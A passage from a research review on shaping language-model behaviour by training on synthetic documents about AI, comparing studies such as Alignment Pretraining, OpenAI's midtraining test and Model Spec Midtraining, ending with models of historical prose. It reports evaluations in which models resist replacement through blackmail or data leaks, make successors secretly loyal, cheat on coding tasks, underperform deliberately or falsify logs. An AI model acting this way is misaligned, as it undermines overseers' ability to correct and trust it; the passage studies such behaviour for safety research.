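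Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in its production models. Some subjects, such as attacking and defending a computer system, may overlap too much to separate. It is also unknown whether post-training would undo the separation by spreading a module's knowledge into the shared weights.

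## Pre-training on documents about how AI systems behave

A corpus can teach a model bad habits as well as dangerous knowledge, and AI developers particularly worry about habits learned from text about AI. Web text includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or overpower people, both in science fiction and in research on AI risk. A base model learns to predict how these systems behave, and it may behave the same way when post-training gives it the role of an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, a developer might prevent it by changing the descriptions of AI in the corpus, which could require pre-training again.

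In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pre-trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on 50 billion more. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

### Four versions of the corpus

The baseline model was pre-trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI. The list flagged any document that named an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "RLHF", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, much of it harmless.

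The other two models were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed them behaving badly.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Tice and colleagues count the second choice as misaligned. For 2,671 questions, they generated synthetic documents that put an AI system in a similar situation, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

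The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the questions with matching documents and 40% of the time on the textbook questions. Adding good examples cut these rates to 9% and 6%, while filtering out bad ones cut them only to 31% and 22%. Doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised the rate to 51% on the questions with matching documents and made no difference on the textbook questions.

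### After identical post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, based mostly on Olmo 3's, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. They also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late, either during midtraining or in an extra one-billion-token stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. The last column shows the results when a system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

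| Documents about AI | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good behaviour, extra stage only | 1% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
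| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad behaviour, extra stage only | 74% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With the system prompt, the model that had good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The gap between the two models in log-odds was about 2.1 before post-training and 1.6 after, so most of it remained.

However, the post-training did little to target this habit. Its safety examples mainly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why their best models made misaligned choices slightly more often after post-training. Post-training aimed at the same situations might have closed the gap.

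The results for bad examples don't fit the hypothesis well. The model given them throughout pre-training did clearly better than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly, as sometimes happens with toxic text. But then the models given bad examples only late should also have benefited, and they did worse than the baseline. The bad examples also explained why the AI system had rejected the good option, which may have taught the model to tell good options from bad ones, but this doesn't explain the effect of timing either. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

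Tice and colleagues continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, which had nothing to do with how AI systems behave. If pre-training exerts a constant pull, as elasticity implies, the models should have drifted back towards their base versions, but they stayed roughly where post-training had left them. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, however, had reported that the baseline model returned to its pre-trained rate after about 120 million tokens. The later experiment is better evidence because it used about six times as many tokens, but the disagreement makes neither result very secure.

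### How close the test is to the training data

Thousands of documents described situations like those in each test question, so the fall from 45% to 9% might reflect little more than the model's familiarity with those situations. The textbook questions, which had no matching documents, only partly address this concern because Claude wrote them in the same format and on many of the same subjects as the other questions.

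Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories in place of the synthetic documents. One consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The stories were far less effective than the documents, even though one collection was larger. Tice and colleagues think this may be because most of a story is plot and scenery. A commenter on the earlier version thought the documents more likely worked because they resembled the test. On a personality questionnaire, the documents made little difference to general traits, and post-training removed most of their effect on traits such as manipulativeness.

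Ordinary training can also produce similar scores. With the same system prompt, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models of similar size chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. These models had far more pre-training, but no added documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure whether a model gives the approved answer when that answer is obvious. This is a reasonable test for a small base model, but weak evidence of what a capable model would do when it isn't given a set of options.

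### Adding the documents late

After post-training, the model trained on the good examples only in the extra stage did almost as well as the one trained on them throughout, with only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Their rates were 15.2% and 13.2% without a system prompt, and the same as each other with one.

The extra stage would be much cheaper than a full run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, or roughly $35,000 at rental prices. The stage used under 0.2% as many tokens, so by token count it would take about 40 hours. A developer could also apply it to an existing base model and try again if it failed.

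The change from late training was larger at first but much less stable. In log-odds, the extra-stage model moved about 3 units back towards misaligned choices during post-training without a system prompt, while the model with examples throughout moved only about 0.4. This resembles the finding that early exposure to music text helped a model retain its musical ability through later fine-tuning. But two other differences could also explain the result. The model with examples throughout saw ten times as many of them, and the extra-stage model started post-training with a more extreme score, which left it more room to move back.

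The models trained on the documents scored somewhat lower on general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the baseline, 45% for the model with good examples throughout and 47% for the two late versions. The largest drops were 11 points, on school science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the decline the documents caused.

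Pre-training on these documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pre-training corpus gave consistently better results than the others.

The documents address only one possible source of bad behaviour. Another commenter on the earlier version argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with its own goals would have a reason to seek it whatever its corpus contained. O'Brien, who co-wrote the paper, has since written that self-fulfilling misalignment is real but may not be the most important risk. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative worry, that a model that understands its own situation well might come to mistrust the developers who planted such documents.

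### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models from 2025. The researchers took a model that had finished ordinary pre-training and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number about bad behaviour. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

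After all this training, the copy trained on good examples did best on the two-option questions and the copy trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had.

The researchers then ran seven chat-based tests. These included real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive replies, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The copy trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. On every test, both did at least as well as the copy trained without the documents.

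In the last group of tests, the models worked as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and others were coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average the three models did not differ significantly, but results varied by task. The copy with good examples did best on tests of collusion and of falsified logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document.

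OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI system in them behaves well or badly, and that reinforcement learning then teaches good behaviour more efficiently. This would fit the surprisingly good result when smaller models were trained on bad examples. But the comparison copy skipped the extra stage instead of training on unrelated documents, so the improvement in chat might have come from the extra training rather than from the subject of the documents.

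### Why the two results differ

The experiments differed in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, late |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Example answers and preference pairs, some on safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, none on safety |
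| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat and agent tasks, with reasoning before the answer |

Differences in the kind of test probably explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's three models differed on the two-option questions but hardly differed on the other tests, although each model's size, documents and post-training were the same in every test. Tice and colleagues ran no realistic chat or agent tests because their models were too weak for agent tasks. Both groups found effects in the same direction on the one test they shared.

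Size may explain why the effect on that test was smaller, since the larger model already chose the aligned action most of the time without any documents and had less room to improve. The number of document tokens is a less likely explanation, because 500 million tokens in the extra stage nearly eliminated misaligned choices in the small base model. A larger model might need more, but other researchers have changed the behaviour of models with more than 100 billion weights using 190 to 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The other possible explanations are when the documents were added and the kind of post-training, and later experiments have tested both.

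### The same text, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late insertion of the same training data. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a pre-training corpus, judging each text by a list of principles. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The comments made up only 0.55% of all tokens. One model with three billion weights trained on them throughout a run of 500 billion tokens, while another trained on them only at the end. The loss covered the same tokens for both models.

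The researchers gave the models identical supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the fine-tuning had targeted. The model with early comments favoured the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than a model with none. In a pair of smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about four points, so the advantage of starting early may grow with scale. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones at making models refuse harmful requests despite jailbreaks.

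Tice and colleagues had found little difference between inserting the documents early and inserting them late. One possible explanation for the differing results is that late training is enough for situations the documents describe, while early training helps the model generalize to others. If so, OpenAI's documents may have had no effect on agent tasks partly because they were inserted late.

The early advantage appeared on the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning answers were in the same voice as the comments. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, the model made little use of what it had learned. Further training on chemistry weakened the good behaviour of every model, though the early ones kept their lead. Mixing in 5% of the earlier safety examples largely restored the good behaviour. Minder and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They measured the probability of each option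 instead of letting the models answer freely, because models this small often hedge or refuse.

### The kind of post-training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when another crew is cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

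When the fine-tuning was repeated with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the cheapest crew was chosen contrary to the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before. This resembles OpenAI's result, in which the documents affected answers to questions about AI behaviour but not the behaviour itself.

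Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues used an artificial setting and ran most versions only once, but the comparison supports the view that reinforcement learning partly caused OpenAI's weaker result.

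Even ordinary fine-tuning can remove the effect if the model was trained on few such documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The comparison also favoured the documents, which supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

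*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Alignment Pretraining*, tests a way to prevent emergent misalignment, which the earlier method failed to do. The researchers added a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to the documents, the token marks a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave for the sake of research, while remaining well behaved outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. In a model with 120 billion weights, misaligned answers on broad tests fell from 41% to 17%, but the method did not work reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion weights. Doing the harmful fine-tuning with a system prompt that told the model to give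 dangerous advice worked at least as well and required no midtraining.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer could distinguish between most of the possible explanations without pre-training a new model. They would take one base model and train three copies on equal amounts of text: one on documents about good behaviour, one on documents about bad behaviour, and one on documents in the same style on an unrelated subject. Each copy would then get a short round of instruction training so that it could attempt agent tasks. The developer would make two versions of each resulting model, giving one preference training and the other reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They would run the two-option questions and the agent tasks before and after this last stage.

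If the copies already behaved alike on agent tasks before reinforcement learning, the cause would be that the documents' effect failed to generalise to those tasks. If they differed before it and only reinforcement learning removed the difference, the cause would be the kind of post-training. The unrelated documents would show whether OpenAI's improvement in chat came from the documents' subject or just from extra training. Repeating the experiment with a larger dose of documents and a second model size would test whether either factor explains the result. OpenAI also recommends checking whether the documents merely make a model better at recognising tests, since that could improve its scores without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

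Only testing when to insert the documents requires new pre-training runs. One run would spread the documents through the corpus, and another would save the same documents for the end. The study by Minder and colleagues is the closest so far, but it did not include reinforcement learning or agent tasks.

Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is preparing part of this experiment. It plans to start with a base model with 120 billion weights, which it considers about as capable as o4-mini, and train models from it through midtraining and early fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on agent tasks. It now describes alignment pre-training as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and has moved away from full pre-training runs, partly because AI companies told it that they can adopt a change to midtraining more easily.

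## Training on written principles between pre-training and fine-tuning

The documents tested by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI described AI systems in general. Developers usually care more about their own assistant, and some have written down how it should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anthropic's constitution, presented in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses it in training.

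Developers usually teach such principles by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which the assistant acts on them. But examples cover only a small share of the situations a model will encounter, and different principles may fit the same examples. Some researchers therefore train the model on documents about the principles before fine-tuning it. This approach falls between light fine-tuning and retraining on a new corpus, since it changes what the model has learned without repeating pre-training.

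### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used three steps:

1. A language model writes a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec, including the reasons behind it.
2. The base model trains on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to act on the spec, using example conversations.

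Li and colleagues showed that training a model on documents about a spec can change what it learns from later fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning data consisted of conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it values affordable things or because it favours American things. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 base model, with eight billion weights, on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions.

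The kind of calculation used earlier for emergent misalignment also shows why the documents could decide the outcome. If A and B are two explanations of the fine-tuning data D, then

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

Both explanations predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the last factor is one and the preferences don't change the odds set by the documents. This is only a rough guide to what gradient descent does.

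There is a simpler possibility, which is that documents about pro-American values make a model more pro-American whatever fine-tuning follows. Baines and colleagues tested this by repeating the cheese experiment on six models from different families. They measured how much the two stages achieved together beyond what each achieved alone:

interaction = score with both − score with fine-tuning only − score with documents only + score with neither

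For example, if the four scores were 0.60, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30, the interaction would be 0.15. Of the twelve results (six models, each tested on two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama itself showed a clear interaction for pro-American values and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, but their results suggest that the cheese effect is real in some models but does not appear reliably across models.

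### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model managing a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools or emails. The test started from two Qwen models that had already been through post-training, so the documents did not come strictly between pre-training and fine-tuning.

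| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5, either stage alone worked much less well than the two combined. On Qwen3, the documents added much less, and when Baines and colleagues remeasured the released models, the gap was only three percentage points (14% against 11%).

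The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 did as well as it would have with about 40 times as many examples without them. For Qwen3, the factor was about 60 for examples without written reasoning and 10 for examples with it. But after fine-tuning on 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. A harder test would be needed to show whether the documents achieve anything that more fine-tuning could not.

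### Rules and reasons

A spec can state rules alone or also explain them. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into many smaller rules. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in how often a model misinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the reasons.

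In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from fine-tuning at Anthropic. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to do something harmful in situations much like those of the test. The average rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

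In the most efficient dataset, which was less like the test, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave considered answers in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude had revised each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this revision, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%.

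The reasons themselves may not cause the effect. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model to box its final answers to mathematics questions, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each example began with a sentence stating the policy. But a neutral sentence unrelated to boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this.

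### Claude and Gemini

Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training when they worked as agents, and treated a blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude.

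The researchers trained the models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters to change what the models fell back on. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers also converted the documents into questions and answers, but these taught the content of the constitution less well. They suggest that this is because models already learn facts from documents, whereas training on answers about an unfamiliar subject may teach the assistant to make things up. The experiments on implanting facts raised the same risk.

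Kutasov and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on four versions of one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the three that had been trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. In OpenAI's experiment the effects of documents mostly faded, but the two experiments differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI's documents also used invented scenarios and included no statement of principles.

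Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so those models' better behaviour is weak evidence that the documents helped. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating, and they want rewards that agree with the constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one way to do this. After training on the documents and fine-tuning, the model goes through a short round of reinforcement learning in which a second model checks each answer against the constitution.

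In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind described a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, midtrained the model on invented forum threads, emails and papers in which Gemini showed those traits, and then fine-tuned it on chats. They tested it in four settings unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. Fine-tuning on chats improved results on all four tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the gain from fine-tuning.

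The researchers spent weeks on versions of midtraining that brought no benefit, many of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Models from early versions could list the traits when asked about good principles for an AI but did not reliably show them in conversation. Results seemed to improve when the researchers started from the pre-trained model instead of one that had already learned to chat, and when they used a fuller document that explained how to weigh the traits against one another.

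The chat data also had side effects. Some examples were meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?".

### The ship-dispatch task

The strongest evidence against relying on midtraining comes from the dispatch experiments by Baines and colleagues. Their charter is a set of rules for assigning trading voyages to crews without regard to price. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally the one with the lowest registry number.

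Suppose two crews qualify. One has made four voyages this year and asks for 900 coins, and the other has made seven and asks for 600. Someone following the charter would choose the first crew, while someone seeking profit would choose the second. If the first crew asked for only 500 coins, both motives would lead to the same choice, so an example of that choice wouldn't show which motive was behind it. Most of the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous in this way.

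The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the charter when it conflicted with profit. The comparison model was midtrained on unrelated text.

| The 8,192 fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% |
| 164 replaced with choices of the cheapest crew against the charter | 13% | 5% |
| 164 replaced with choices of the charter's crew against profit | 92% | 77% |
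| All following the charter against profit | 98% | 98% |

The first two rows contain the fall from 90% to 13% described earlier. In the third row, 164 clear examples raised the rate from 37% to 77% without any charter documents, most of the gain from 190 million tokens of documents. In a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the examples raised the rate more than the documents did (85% against 75%).

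The documents still had some effect in the second row, where the gap between the two models shrank from about 2.7 to 1.0 in log-odds. More documents made little difference, since a model midtrained on a billion tokens still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the conflicting examples. The same happened in the other direction. A model midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, but 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

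The odds formula makes this less surprising. The ambiguous examples multiply the odds by one, however many there are, so the 164 conflicting examples supply all the evidence about motive. If each were only 10% more likely under the profit motive, together they would shift the odds by a factor of 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million, enough to outweigh most priors.

After the conflicting examples, the model also abandoned the charter more often as the extra cost of the right crew rose, whereas after ambiguous fine-tuning it kept to the charter even when that crew was much more expensive. A developer who tested only by asking questions would have missed this change, because the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

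Midtraining held up somewhat better when Baines and colleagues added conflicting examples to the company email test. With 2% of the fine-tuning answers reversed, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time after midtraining on the documents and 65% without it. The other 98% clearly supported the spec, whereas the remaining examples in the dispatch task were neutral. With 20% reversed, the midtrained model returned to its original level of about 67%.

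Li and colleagues had found their method more robust than this. But in their version of the experiment, the model trained on the documents took harmful actions about half the time before they added any opposing examples, which left little room for it to get worse. That starting rate also doesn't match the 5% in their main result, which Baines and colleagues reproduced.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

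Developers hope that midtraining will teach principles they cannot demonstrate in every situation. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that all followed the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. The examples left out the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, which the midtraining documents covered. The models learned the other five rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. On cases that depended on the two missing rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-weight Gemma's from 26% to 37%.

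Even this may overstate how much a model can learn from a description, because about half of the documents worked through specific cases. A 12-billion-weight Gemma midtrained on such documents and then fine-tuned on ambiguous examples followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 22% without midtraining. The figure fell to 37% when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases with general descriptions.

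The same weakness appeared with an invented programming language, a variant of Python with unusual rules. The models learned the rules shown in the fine-tuning examples but became less likely to follow those found only in the documents. Reinforcement learning raised a larger reasoning model's use of the rules found only in the documents to about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

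This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, in which training on stories that weren't about blackmail reduced blackmail. The difference may come from the kind of principle being taught. Pre-training teaches a model a lot about decent people, who would refuse to blackmail anyone, so training the assistant to resemble them can change its behavior in many situations at once. But ordinary text doesn't link fairness to a crew's deferrals in the current quarter, and a model can't infer that rule from the other six. The dispatch task may therefore be a fair test of training on detailed company policy but a harsh test of training on broad values.

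### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

As described earlier, reinforcement learning without written reasoning cut the documents' effect in the dispatch task to eight points, even though every reward was compatible with the charter. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may be smaller than the 34% in Baines and colleagues' text implies, because their full results list charter rates of 40% with the documents and 20% without, a gap of 20 points.

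When the model wrote out its reasoning, midtraining on the documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced that advantage only slightly. So even in this task, reinforcement learning does not always erase the effect of midtraining.

The larger loss may have occurred because the charter was harder to follow than the profit motive. Finding the cheapest crew takes some addition, while applying the charter takes up to seven comparisons in the right order. A model that tries to follow the charter and makes mistakes will receive less reward than one that looks for the lowest price, although both rules give the same correct answers. If so, the reward favoured profit in practice, even though it was neutral in principle. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it gives the model the answer. Baines and colleagues did not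 test this explanation.

### Later training on unrelated data

Most later training has nothing to do with a model's principles, so de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether harmless training would remove them. They took two Qwen3-32B models released by Li and colleagues, one only fine-tuned and the other midtrained first, and trained both further on general instructions paired with Qwen3-32B's own answers. Both then took harmful actions more often in the company email test. At its worst point, the model with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of the improvement, and the midtrained model 39%.

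For example, if the original training had cut harmful actions from 40% to 10%, losing 88% of that improvement would bring the rate back to about 36%, and losing 39% would bring it to about 22%. The experiment used one run per model, so the exact figures could easily change, but the difference is large.

Li and colleagues had fine-tuned Qwen on answers written by Claude. In the model without midtraining, this reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from about 70% to 46%. Further training on Qwen's own answers restored the accuracy but eroded the good behaviour. When de la Fuente and Conmy instead mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers into the original fine-tuning, the model scored 69% on GPQA and took harmful actions only 4% of the time. Adding them afterwards also restored the score, but harmful actions returned to roughly their original level.

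The results of the wash-out test and the dispatch experiments are compatible. When later examples are consistent with either of two motives, the documents can determine which one the model follows. Unrelated training weakens the documents' effect, but more slowly than it weakens the effect of fine-tuning alone. A few examples that contradict the documents can override them, especially if nothing else in the data supports the principle.

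Later training on unrelated data can sometimes remove most of the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about compassion for animals, and most of the advantage this gave it had gone after only 2,500 ordinary instructions. They used a small model that had already learned to follow instructions and, unlike Li and colleagues, did not then train it on examples of the same behaviour. The gap narrowed partly because the comparison model's score rose from 40% to 52% during the ordinary training.

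The weak point for a developer is therefore the fine-tuning data that follows the documents. In practice, this data comes from many sources, and some of the answers in it are likely to contradict a written principle unintentionally. The Google DeepMind researchers used a language model to list and count recurring patterns in their data, but the patterns they removed appeared in more than a fifth of the examples. A conflict in 2% of the examples would be much harder to notice.

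## Models of the past: prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Historians and social scientists would like a language model that writes as people did a century ago. They could then study, for example, whether certain novels changed attitudes to marriage by training one model with the novels and another without them. A modern model is an awkward starting point because it learned a hundred years of later words, facts and opinions in pre-training, and these can affect almost anything it writes. Removing them is a much broader change than teaching a false fact or a company's rules. Researchers have tried prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch.

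### Imitating the prose of 1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told GPT-4o when the book was published and asked it to keep the same style, with either one or 20 examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations. Their third model, GPT-1914, had 774 million weights and learned only from books published between 1880 and 1914.

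A classifier trained to predict publication dates guessed dates for each model's text and for the real continuations. The table shows how far each model's distribution of guessed dates diverged from that of the real continuations, with zero meaning the two were identical.

| Model | Divergence from real text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
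| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

The classifier placed most of GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first century, and the extra examples did not help. Fine-tuning did as well as training from scratch. But a classifier can guess a date from superficial stylistic features, so the researchers also tested the models' continuations on expert readers.

For this, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which writers at the time often explained as a fungal disease. Another described a sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of an airless world. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs at a time, and tested it on the rest.

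Readers first judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. Even with doctorates in the period, they found judging plausibility very hard and often disagreed. In a second test, readers tried to pick out the real passage from among the three models' answers. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from the real passages, readers would have chosen each about 43% of the time.

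Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a convincing simulation may require pre-training on old text. The reader test cannot establish this, because it did not include GPT-1914. The model's text was in the right style but often made little sense. In one passage on photography, it wrote that "the exposure must not exceed one second at least".

Fine-tuning on 200 passages cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 would have cost $1,440 at commercial rates. The first figure excludes what OpenAI had already spent on GPT-4o-mini, and the second covers a complete but weak model. Fluency makes training from scratch expensive, but very small models can cost less than GPT-1914. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three Polish models, the largest with 349 million weights, on text from 1800 to 1918 for about $104.

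### talkie and its modern twin

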